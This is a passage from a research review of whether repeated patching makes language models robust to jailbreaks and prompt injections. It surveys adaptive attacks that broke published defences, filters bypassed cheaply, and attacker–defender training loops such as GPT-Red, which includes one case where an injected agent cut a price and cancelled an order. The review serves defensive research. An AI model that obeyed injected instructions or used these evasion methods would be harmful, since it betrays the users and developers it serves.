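They give several reasons for the habit. The first is that, when they wrote, bloggers could maintain lists of working jailbreaks, while a new defence took substantial effort and often failed against other kinds of attack. One four-word phrase overrode developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. Developers also add safety training after a model has learned everything else. Similarly, the designers of the internet's routing system did not build in a way to check who was announcing a route, and network operators still occasionally misdirect one another's traffic.

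Their main comparison is with memory-safety errors, which let an attacker read or overwrite parts of a computer's memory. These errors make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year, despite decades of defensive research. The lasting remedies are to prove the code correct or to use a language, such as Rust, that prevents such errors. Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft draw a more hopeful lesson from one such error, the buffer overflow. Both lessons can be right, since layers of defence may limit the damage from a type of flaw that programmers keep producing.

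Williams-King and colleagues predict that attackers will keep winning until developers adopt more principled defences, ideally ones with mathematical guarantees. They cite NASA's software as an example of much stricter engineering. Ordinary professional code has 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines. NASA spent about $30 million a year to get that down to 0.01 on a program of 400,000 lines, or about four bugs. Developers can evidently make failures very rare if they spend enough. But it helps that programmers can read code line by line, which nobody can yet do with the weights of a large model.

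### A counting model

How long patching takes depends on how many failures there are, how easily testers find them and how many new ones each fix creates. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose an AI model has 100 failures, and each round of testing has a 5% chance of finding any given one, which the developer then fixes. After 20 rounds, about 36 remain ($100 \times 0.95^{20}$). The number halves roughly every 14 rounds.

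Now suppose that each fix creates $b$ new failures on average, as easy to find as the old ones. Fixing the original 100 creates $100b$ more, fixing those creates $100b^2$, and so on. If $b$ is below 1, the total number of repairs approaches

$$100(1 + b + b^2 + \dots) = \frac{100}{1-b}$$

| New failures per fix ($b$) | Failures left after 20 rounds | Total repairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 100 |
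| 0.2 | 44 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | No end |
| 1.5 | 164 | No end |

At $b = 1$ each repair creates one new failure on average, and above 1 patching makes the model steadily worse. The claim that patches breed failures faster than they remove them therefore means that $b$ is above 1. Even at $b = 0.9$, the developer does ten times as much work as the original failures required.

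The least realistic part of this model is that every failure is equally likely to be found. Suppose instead that testers have a 9.5% chance per round of finding each of 50 failures and a 0.5% chance of finding each of the other 50. The average is still 5%, and fixes still create no new failures. But after 20 rounds, 52 failures remain instead of 36, and after 100 rounds, 30 remain instead of fewer than one. The testers remove most of the easy failures early, so most of the remaining ones are hard to find.

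They may also misread their own progress. In the unequal case, the number of failures found per round drops from 5 to about 0.9 by the end of round 20. A developer who assumed that testers still found 5% of the remaining failures each round would conclude that about 17 were left, a third of the true number. This error matters less if the remaining failures are just as hard for attackers to find. But a red team that works only in English may rarely find a failure that a Portuguese speaker would come across in a day.

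### The record in ordinary software

Programmers have been through far more patch cycles than AI developers, and the results are better documented. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether finding and fixing security flaws was worthwhile. Rescorla argued that if a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and tells nobody, there is no reason to expect break-ins from it until attackers find it themselves or learn of it from a researcher's disclosure. Finding and fixing a flaw therefore does the most good when attackers would soon have found it anyway.

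Rescorla also looked for signs that flaws were running out. He found no convincing decline in the reporting rate for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. Reports on Red Hat 6.2 did decline, but other factors may explain that. He estimated that it takes between 10 months and 3.5 years to find half of a system's flaws.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, doubted his data, which did not reliably record when each flaw had entered the code. They traced flaws through the full change history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. Between May 1998 and November 2005, people reported 140 vulnerabilities in it. Of these, 87 were "foundational", meaning they were already in the code when the study began.

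Reports of foundational flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter estimate that by the end of the period people had found about 68% of these flaws, which would leave roughly 42. The decline was slow, and half of the flaws that people found took at least 2.6 years to find.

The equal-chances model predicts an exponential decline, which did not fit the data. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and only one performed acceptably. In that model, early repairs reduce the rate of new reports more than later ones do, as one would expect if the easy flaws are found first.

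OpenBSD also gained flaws as it grew. The other 53 arrived with later code, and the version with the most flaws per line added security software, though security code may attract more scrutiny. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, a study that danakj (2024) quoted on a Chromium mailing list, found no evidence that programmers were introducing significantly fewer new vulnerabilities over time.

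All such counts depend on how hard people look, so a fall in reports could mean fewer flaws or fewer people searching. Ozment and Schechter had no record of search effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

Fixes to operating systems give a rough idea of $b$. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes to Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial system, and judged that at least 14.8% to 24.4% were incorrect and had affected users. For concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with one another, the share was 39%. These percentages probably overstate the number of new bugs, because an incorrect fix may only fail to cure the old one. Unfamiliarity with the code was part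 of the problem, as in 27% of the incorrect fixes the programmer had never before touched the files involved.

*An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) directly counted the new bugs caused by fixes for regressions, which are bugs that break something that used to work. Of 1,542 code changes that fixed a regression, 60 (about 4%) caused another. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could not trace every bug to the change that caused it. In one case, a graphics fix caused a second bug, the fix for that caused a third, and the whole repair took 290 days.

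If $b$ is roughly between 0.04 and 0.24, the formula gives between 104 and 132 repairs for every 100 original failures. Software patches create new failures, but far fewer than they remove.

Incomplete fixes have been a larger problem. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, tracks zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. Stone (2022) counted 18 of them from the start of 2022 to 15 June, and at least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Beer (2022), also on the team, found this consistent with attackers taking "the path of least resistance". Yudkowsky's argument would predict the same of a human attacker. Over the full year, 17 of 41 zero-days were variants, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*.

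These variants may be leftover failures. A vendor who searches for similar flaws after each report could remove many of them before attackers find them. Encouragingly, exploited zero-days in browsers fell from 26 in 2021 to 15 in 2022, which Security Affairs attributes partly to browser makers' efforts to prevent exploitation. In The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities*, Stone reports that attackers were increasingly using the same flaws, so one fix often disabled several attackers' tools. This partly answers Rescorla's doubt, since it suggests that different attackers often find the same flaws.

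### Why models may differ from code

Programmers can usually fix a flaw by changing a few lines and leaving the rest alone, and at least 61% of OpenBSD's code was the same at the end of the study as at the start. Retraining a model to fix one failure can affect its other behavior, because its learned patterns share weights, so $b$ could be larger for models than for code. Patching a separate filter should carry less of this risk, although the filter may itself be a trained model with the same problem.

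Retraining can also fix more than the reported failure. If a model learns the general idea behind a refusal, one patch may fix thousands of variants of that failure, which changing one line of code seldom does. A model's failures could therefore run out faster than a program's.

It is also unclear what number should replace the 100. Programmers can usually agree that two reports describe the same bug, because one change fixes both. Two jailbreaks that differ by a sentence may have the same cause or different ones, and nobody can yet reliably tell which by looking inside the model. What counts as a failure also depends on judgement. An attacker who overwrites a program's memory has plainly broken it, but reasonable people disagree about whether some chatbot answers are harmful.

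OpenBSD's improvement depended on old code staying in use for years while people searched it for flaws. AI developers often replace a model within months. They may train the new model on the safety data from every earlier patch, but it has different weights and new abilities, and some of those abilities create new ways to fail. The supply of failures could then keep growing even if every patch worked well and $b$ were close to zero.

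The software record therefore makes a slow decline plausible for a model that stays in service and receives careful patches, but it can't be used to estimate $b$. To estimate $b$, a developer would have to attack and repair the same model over many rounds and check after each repair for failures it caused.

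## Experiments: attackers adapting to one fix

The simplest experiment on patching has a single round, in which someone adds a defence to a model and an attacker who can react to that defence tries to get past it. Published defences have mostly done badly in such tests, though some recent ones that learn from observed attacks have held up better.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried to break twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. This is the test that *AutoPI* cites. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The defences fall into four families.

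| Family | What the defence does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds wording that marks outside text, repeats the user's request or steers the model away from harm | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training | Retrains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ every case, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | Puts a separate detector before or after the model | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
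| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel every case |

The rates are not comparable between rows because each defence was tested in roughly the way its inventors had tested it. For most of the prompt-injection defences, this meant AgentDojo, a public test in which an AI agent does office tasks such as handling email. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks, but both let through more than 95% of attacks that adapted.

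Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, each of which repeatedly proposed an attack, checked how well it did, and revised the promising attempts. The first was a program that calculated its revisions from the target model's internal workings. The second was a language model that got better at attacking through reinforcement learning. The third was a program that kept a pool of attempts and had a language model rewrite the best ones. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people who entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and together beat all 40 challenges.

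People still had an edge over the programs. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both had tried, the contestants collectively succeeded every time, while the rewriting program succeeded in 69% with up to 800 attempts at each. The best single contestant managed 75%. (A crowd of several hundred gets many more fresh starts than one run of a program, so the collective figure flatters the humans somewhat.)

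These success rates show that a well-equipped attacker can get through, but they show very little about how hard it was. Nasr and colleagues say they deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power, because they consider a defence insecure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary AI chips. That is a reasonable standard for a defence, but judging a patch cycle also requires knowing how much effort each attack took.

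Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo results do include one measure of effort, the median number of attempts before the first success. Without any defence, the rewriting program broke Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, with a median of 13 attempts. Spotlighting made almost no difference, as the program still succeeded in 99% of scenarios, with a median of 14 attempts. The defence worked better on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, where it cut the program's success rate from 75% to 47%, although they expect that a larger budget would break it there too.

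### Defences trained on known attacks

The training family is the closest match to patching, because it relies on known attacks to teach a model to resist new ones. Three of the twelve defences belong to it:

- **Circuit Breakers** trains a model against jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past it on 100% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a public collection.
- **StruQ** trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in data. Its inventors tested whether an attacker could make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. The same attacker managed this in every case.
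- **MetaSecAlign** also targets prompt injection. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the rewriting program raised that to 96%.

MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and Nasr and colleagues attacked both, which gives something close to a before-and-after comparison.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Success of AgentDojo's standard fixed attack | 35% | 5% |
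| Success of the adaptive attack | 100% | 96% |
| Median attempts to first success | 14 | 37 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 57% | 73% |

The retraining clearly worked against the old attack, and the model became no less useful. An adaptive attacker usually got through, but the median number of attempts needed was two to three times as high, leaving out scenarios where the attack never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues conclude that MetaSecAlign offers "essentially no protection" against adaptive attackers. It offers little against one who can make 800 attempts, but it would noticeably hinder a casual attacker who gives up after 20.

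The researchers see the same pattern as in earlier work on image classifiers. Training on a fixed collection of attacks taught the classifiers to resist those attacks and not much else. Generating new attacks against the current version throughout training did help, but it protected only against the kinds of attack generated. A single round of retraining can't show whether repeated retraining does the same for language models.

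*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested seven of the twelve defences with different attackers. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that had done best against fixed attacks, including MetaSecAlign. That rate is still high but far below 96%, so the size of the failure depends on the attacker as well as the defence. The paper attributes the failures to training examples that cover too few attack strategies. This fits Nasr and colleagues' finding that their reinforcement-learning attacker used a single type of disguise in most of its attempts against trained defences. Such a gap in training coverage is a leftover failure, like the burglar trick that still worked in Portuguese.

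### Filters and hidden checks

PIGuard, the filter that resisted attacks best, was also one of the most disruptive. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without PIGuard and 39% with it. Only the filter changed, so the drop is an induced failure of the milder kind.

Researchers have also bypassed filters that companies run in their own products. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that an automated attack, which took months to develop, found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 for about $210.

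*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to test nine defenses meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check can work well when the exact secrets are known in advance, but nobody can list every harmful answer a chatbot might give, so this success probably doesn't extend to jailbreaks in general.

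The tests of MELON, one of the hidden checks, show most directly how a defence can shape the attack. At first the rewriting program had no information about MELON, yet it succeeded 76% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B. When Nasr and colleagues gave it full details of the defence, it quickly produced attacks tailored to MELON's check, and the rate rose to 95%. These attacks are adaptations, since nobody would have written them without MELON. However, they depend on Llama following instructions hidden in its data, which it already did with no defence.

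### Fixing a jailbreak from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) reported a more hopeful result a year earlier in *Rapid Response*. They assumed that no defence will stop every jailbreak and asked how quickly a developer could block a new type after seeing it once or a few times.

Peng and colleagues used six known jailbreak strategies and three models, GPT-4o and two small open ones, each with a filter on incoming requests. The defender saw one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, covering many different harmful requests, and the defender retrained the filter on these and on harmless messages. The researchers then adjusted the filter so that it would block about as many ordinary requests as before.

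The success rate of new attacks using the same six strategies then fell more than 240-fold. Peng and colleagues also tested a variant of each strategy that the defender had never seen, such as one that disguised the request with a different code. The success rate of these variants fell more than 15-fold. Most of the improvement came from the imitations. Attacks across both sets succeeded about 12% of the time when the defender retrained only on repeated copies of the observed examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it used the full set of imitations.

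This is good evidence that a patch can prevent failures well beyond the one that prompted it. But the variants are a much weaker test than a live attacker. Peng and colleagues chose them before the defender retrained anything, so they had to guess what might get through. A live attacker sees which attempts fail and changes them. Even an attacker who learns nothing can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is about 48%.

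Spotlighting and MetaSecAlign also looked excellent against attacks chosen in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works may be able to design strategies that exploit it, and they call for more research on this.

### Later tests of learning from attacks

Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, now runs a version of this idea in its guardrail product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which looks for attacks and harmful topics the filter has missed, writes about 4,000 training examples for each, and retrains the filter. People confirm each new threat and take over if the system fails. One update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did it by hand. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The other was an attack in a language with little training data, which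 the system handed over to people after two failed tries.

The tests in that paper, though, use attacks collected from customers' traffic or reproduced from published research, not attacks designed in response to the update. The results do suggest that a fix doesn't have to make a filter less useful. After the update for role-play, the share of harmless role-play messages that the filter wrongly blocked in the test fell from 67% to under 2%, and the filter caught slightly more of the harmful ones.

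*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tests its method against attackers that react. The method does not change the model's weights. After each conversation, the same model, given different instructions, judges whether it did something harmful. If so, the system writes a general rule about what went wrong. For each later request, it adds the most relevant rules to the model's instructions.

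Two automated attackers that revise their attempts after each answer succeeded against an undefended DeepSeek V4 Flash on 98% and 50% of harmful requests. The learned rules cut those rates to 17.8% and 7.8%, while Llama Guard 3, a filter that doesn't learn, cut them only to 97.9% and 39.9%. The jailbreaks that still worked against the learned rules also took more rounds. In one run of 100 requests, the stronger attacker succeeded 98 times without the rules, in a median of 3 rounds, and 10 times with them, in a median of 11.5.

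Le and colleagues then tested how much each part of the method contributed. Reminding the model of past successful attacks reduced the stronger attacker's success rate from 98% to 42%. Turning those attacks into rules lowered it to 28%, and merging related rules under broader ones lowered it to 17.8%. As with the imitations in *Rapid Response*, a fix worked better when it covered a family of attacks instead of one instance.

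Another experiment, using a different model, GLM-5.2, tested freezing the rules partway through. The attacker succeeded on 23.4% of requests with no defence, 13.4% when the rules were frozen after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when the system kept learning. Most of the benefit therefore came from the early fixes, which remained useful as the attacker continued. Rules learned from attacks also raised refusals modestly, from 0% to 5.1%, on one set of harmless tasks.

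These results are much better than those of the twelve defences, but the attackers were also weaker. They were existing programs with a fixed budget for each request, and nobody redesigned them to beat this defence. Nasr and colleagues criticize this practice of testing a defence with general-purpose attacks and then calling it robust. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do worse against attacks that are very different from earlier ones.

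A fix can also work much better against some attacks than others. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), researchers built a guard for AI agents that load add-on "skills", then reran the same attacking program against it with the same settings and three rounds of revision. The attacks' success rate fell in all six risk categories. It dropped from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on privacy and data, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% in the hardest category. A developer who looked only at the average could miss a category where the fix had helped little.

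As of November 2026, prompt injection remains unsolved even for the strongest models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 attempts and 66% at the full budget. In an earlier test, half of the successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked within 13 attempts. The tests differ, so the improvement is hard to measure, and nobody has shown how much of it is due to patches. Attackers are improving too. In the 2026 study, they found more successful injections when they could use a database of strategies and update it during the attack, which resembles the copying that makes jailbreaks spread.

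### What would count as breeding

A defence that breaks under adaptive attack has at least some leftover failures. But in all these experiments the researchers told the attackers to keep looking, so the results can't show that a fix produces new attacks by prompting people to search for new methods.

The experiments could show whether a fix creates new weaknesses, if researchers also replayed each new attack on the unpatched model. To count as bred by the patch, the attack must fail there, or at least work less well. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

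| Attacks developed against | Success on the old version | Success on the patched version |
|---|---|---|
| The old version | 60% | 5% |
| The patched version, if the failures are leftovers | 55% | 55% |
| The patched version, if the patch induced them | 5% | 55% |

Someone who tests only the patched version sees 55% in each of the last two cases. Nasr and colleagues attacked many models both with and without a defence, but they ran a separate attack on each version. Their results therefore show how hard each version is to break, but not whether an attack found on one would have worked on the other.

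Their contest shows how misleading separate attacks can be. For five of the defences, contestants attacked the same task with and without the defence, on six models each. Attacks succeeded more often with the defence in 17 of the 30 pairs, less often in 10, and equally often in 3. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, the success rate was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it.

Attacks succeeded more often against these defences, but this is more likely due to how people used their attempts than to the defences themselves. The contest rewarded the shortest successful attack, so anyone who had found one had a reason to submit many trimmed versions of it, and each success counted towards the rate. The rate rose in 9 of the 12 pairs for PromptGuard and Protect AI, even though these filters only block text and have no obvious way of making the model behind them easier to fool.

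Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeeded with the prompting defences in place and those that succeeded without them. Their rewriting program tried a wide range of approaches but produced no strategy that looked completely new to them.

This suggests that the remaining weaknesses are leftovers from before the defences were added. If the same types of attack work in both cases, the defences probably neither created new weaknesses nor did much to favour some methods over others. In the insecticide model, this would mean that the two kinds of insect survived at about the same rate, so the odds of resistance stayed about the same. The evidence is weak, because two attacks of the same type can still differ in whether they work on a given model. The remark about types also covers only the prompting defences, which don't change the model's weights.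 Retraining does change them, and would be the fix most likely to disturb something else.

The closest match to the missing comparison comes from image classifiers. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) studied attackers who develop an attack on a stand-in model and then use it on the real target. Attacks developed on defended stand-ins worked better, on average, against defended targets than attacks developed on undefended stand-ins, but worse against undefended targets. On one standard set of small images, they reduced the accuracy of undefended targets by about 49 percentage points less. Some individual attacks showed the opposite pattern.

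So an attack can be specific to defended models, but that doesn't prove that the defence added weaknesses, because an attack tuned on one network often works better on that network than on any other. If a developer retrained a chatbot on cookery articles, an attacker might find a jailbreak that works on the new version and fails on the old. This wouldn't mean that the cookery articles had created the weakness in any interesting sense. The copy retrained on neutral material is therefore an essential comparison. A patch is to blame only if attacks found against the patched model transfer back to the old model less well than attacks found against the neutral copy do.

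Researchers could run this comparison now on Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, since anyone can download both. They would need to save the attacks that succeed against each, replay them on the other, and train one extra copy of Llama.

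## Experiments: many rounds of attack and repair

One round of attack can't show where a long series of fixes leads, so several research groups have automated the cycle of attack and repair. One model attacks, another defends, and both learn from the results, sometimes over more than 100,000 encounters. The two models can take turns training or train at the same time.

Each side needs a reward. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, trained an AI agent to do tasks such as banking and shopping while an attacker planted prompt injections in what it read. They scored each encounter like this:

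| Outcome | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fails, user's task done | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Attack fails, user's task not done | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| Attack succeeds | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The attacker gets the 0.05 for submitting a correctly formatted attempt. The defender loses 0.2 when it leaves the task undone, because otherwise it could avoid every penalty by refusing to do anything. If attacks succeed at a rate $p$ and the defender finishes the task whenever they fail, its average reward is $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$. This is higher than the $-0.2$ it would get for refusing everything as long as $p$ is below 60%.

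### Progress or cycling

Ideally, such a loop ends with a defender that resists every attacker it has met, old and new. But it can also go round in circles. The defender learns to resist one trick, forgets how to while learning to resist the next, and the attacker goes back to the first. The current attacker's success against the current defender may look the same in both cases, so a tester has to bring back the old attackers. With invented numbers:

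| Attacker from | Success against newest defender, if there is progress | Success against newest defender, if there is cycling |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2% | 60% |
| Round 2 | 4% | 30% |
| Round 3 (current) | 10% | 10% |

Many researchers train against a memory of earlier rounds to prevent cycling. Zhang and colleagues trained each side partly against frozen earlier versions of the other. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution*, kept successful attacks in a growing archive and retrained the defender on it, along with harmless examples. Memory made only a modest difference in the one comparison Zhang and colleagues ran. Attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time when both sides had trained against past opponents and 28.5% when neither had. Severe cycling would probably have produced a bigger gap, but the test used only one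 attacker.

*DARWIN* gives more direct evidence against cycling. The researchers retrained its defender, a safeguard classifier, as the attacker's library of methods grew from 50 to 200. Later classifiers resisted earlier attackers better, so old weaknesses mostly stayed fixed. Older classifiers did badly against newer attackers. The attacker with 150 methods got past the classifier from the 50-method stage 84% of the time.

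All of this concerns inside attackers, meaning those the defender trained against and later versions of them. A deployed model mostly faces outside attackers, which had no part in the training.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI ran the largest experiment of this kind. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model whose training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent main models. The attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and practised against a varied group of defenders.

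In a typical exercise, a defender was partway through a task, and GPT-Red could change one thing the defender was about to read, such as a search result, an email or a file. GPT-Red could see how the defender reacted to drafts of the attack before submitting a final version. It earned a reward if the attack worked and stayed within the rules, while the defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing the task.

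In a smaller controlled run, the attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then moved on to another. Simple attacks appeared early and more complex ones later. This is attacker adaptation, and here the cause is clear, because an attacker stops earning rewards from a strategy once the defender can resist it. The defender still improved throughout the run, with its resistance to a separate set of test attacks rising almost steadily.

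One of the later discoveries was a class of attack that OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought", after the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Other researchers found it independently at about the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a blog post about the same work, reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.1 had no such training, so the patches can't have created this weakness. It already existed, and the attacker found it only after easier methods had stopped working.

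Wallace and colleagues also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on other versions of GPT-5. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier versions. If safety training had been creating most of the weaknesses, one would expect the opposite. (GPT-Red had practised on a mixture of models, so this falls short of a before-and-after test of a single patch.)

GPT-Red is a very strong attacker. OpenAI rebuilt a public contest in which people had planted injections against AI agents, and GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. Part of its advantage came from testing drafts, since GPT-5.5 did only about as well as the people when it had to write attacks without testing them. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. After practising on a simulation,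 it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

The defender also improved much.OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection uses attacks that a user types in to override the developer's instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed it one sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. It failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections. In the rebuilt contest, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities and no sign that the model was resisting attacks by refusing legitimate requests.

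These results all come from an inside attacker. The evidence on outsiders is thinner. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the original contest, but people had written those against older models, so this was a fixed list rather than an adaptive attack. In a harder test, OpenAI kept some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and some whole types of task, out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these sets. (Grading errors and ambiguous cases keep some of the scores below 100% for any model.)

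Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns and on jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues also say that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

### How well defenders hold against inside attackers

*ARES* also measured its drop from 63.5% to 4.3% with an inside attacker, since the researchers used the same red-teaming method before and after the repair. The method builds each request from lists of topics, personas, goals and tactics, and favours items that have worked before. It sends only single text messages, and the researchers did not design the repair to stop specialised jailbreak techniques.

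*ARES* also repairs the reward model, a separate model that grades answers during training. If the reward model gives a harmful answer a high grade, retraining reinforces the failure. The researchers therefore looked for requests on which both the main model and the reward model failed, and repaired the reward model first. After they repaired both models with 2,000 examples, the main model gave safe answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench 91% of the time. When they repaired only the main model, the rate was 86%, even with 3,000 examples. This agrees with the simulations by Eicher and by Lo and Zhao, where the results depended heavily on the accuracy of the test.

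Zhang and colleagues went further and trained the attacker against the finished defender. They had first trained attacker and defender together, which reduced the success rate of adaptive injections from 41.3% to 25.8%. They then had two stronger models do the same kinds of task while the trained attackers tried to hijack them, and trained the defender to imitate the runs that were both safe and successful. This lowered the rate to 0.2%.

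Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating good examples, but the joint training contributed in two ways. It gave the defender a better starting point, and it produced the attackers that made the examples useful. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by training four defenders on the same number of examples:

| Defender's starting point | Attack success after examples collected under standard attacks | Attack success after examples collected under trained attackers |
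|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Jointly trained model | 9.0% | 0.3% |

They then froze the finished defender and kept training the attacker. The attacker's success rate started at 0.36%, peaked at 0.59% and fell back. Most defences do much worse against adaptive attacks, and the result suggests that there were few weaknesses left for this attacker to find.

When four older attackers each made two attempts at every test case, at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0% of cases, whereas a single attempt had succeeded in 0.3%.

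### Outside attackers

Zhang and colleagues also tested their defender against GPT-5.4, which had played no part in the training. GPT-5.4 attacked a different set of tasks and could revise a failed attack once. It succeeded 37.4% of the time against the original model, 15.8% after the joint training and 14.1% after the imitation step. The imitation step cut GPT-5.4's success rate by only about a tenth, compared with more than a hundredfold for the attacker used in training. The two tests had different attack goals, which may account for some of this gap.

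Training against one attacker may leave a defender exposed to others. *DARWIN* tested defenders released by two earlier projects, LSA (Lifelong Safety Alignment) and MAGIC. LSA retrains an attacker on its successful jailbreaks and trains the defender on the new attacks. MAGIC alternates between training an attacker to reword harmful requests and training the defender. The attacker from *DARWIN* succeeded more than 92% of the time against each of these defenders.

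The earlier training may still have been useful. The same attacker, with up to 60 queries per request, also succeeded 94% of the time against GPT-5.5 on HarmBench, so its success rate is a poor measure of how much harder a defence has made an attack.

Zheng and colleagues found that MAGIC's training protected some models much more than others. They applied it to three models and attacked them with X-Teaming, an outside program that adapts its approach over a conversation. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 81% to 17% on a Qwen model, from 100% to 79% on a Ministral model, and from 99% to 97% on a DeepSeek model.

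A low attack success rate can also be misleading if an agent can barely do its job, because an attacker then has little to hijack. When Zhang and colleagues gave LSA's defenders their own agent tasks, adaptive injections succeeded less than 3% of the time. But those defenders completed only 6% to 8% of the tasks without an attack, compared with 78% for the model Zhang and colleagues had started from. LSA had trained its defenders for conversation rather than tool use.

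### Why outsiders get through

A defender in a training loop learns only from the failures its attacker can find. In *CoER*, both sides started from the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of attacker could expose weaknesses that theirs misses. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a small range of methods. When they used nine defenders, an early version of GPT-Red found attacks suited to each, many of which did not work well on the others.

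As in the counting model with easy and hard failures, a training partner removes the failures it finds easily, but an outsider with different habits may easily find some of those that remain.

The attacker in *DARWIN* also benefits from collecting methods from public sources. Without new outside methods, its success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78% to 52%, a bigger drop than from removing any of the other three components tested. A loop that generates all its own attacks can't use such methods until its attacker reinvents them.

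### How much of the protection transfers

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker that keeps changing produces a more general defence. They first showed how narrow existing defences can be by rewriting 48 standard injections to be less conspicuous while keeping the attacker's goals the same. The injections' success rate rose from 6% to 21% against MetaSecAlign, one of the retrained models that Nasr and colleagues had broken, and from 8% to 54% against TSGuard, a filter.

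Their own attacker searches for injections that the defender is slow to notice, and they retrain the defender on the successful ones. When they replaced this attacker with a fixed list of attacks, attack success fell from 40.4% to 4.5% in three rounds and eventually to zero. When the attacker kept evolving, attack success fell more slowly, from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. But the defender trained against the evolving attacker did better in a separate test, where 4.2% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 9.7% against the defender trained on the fixed list.

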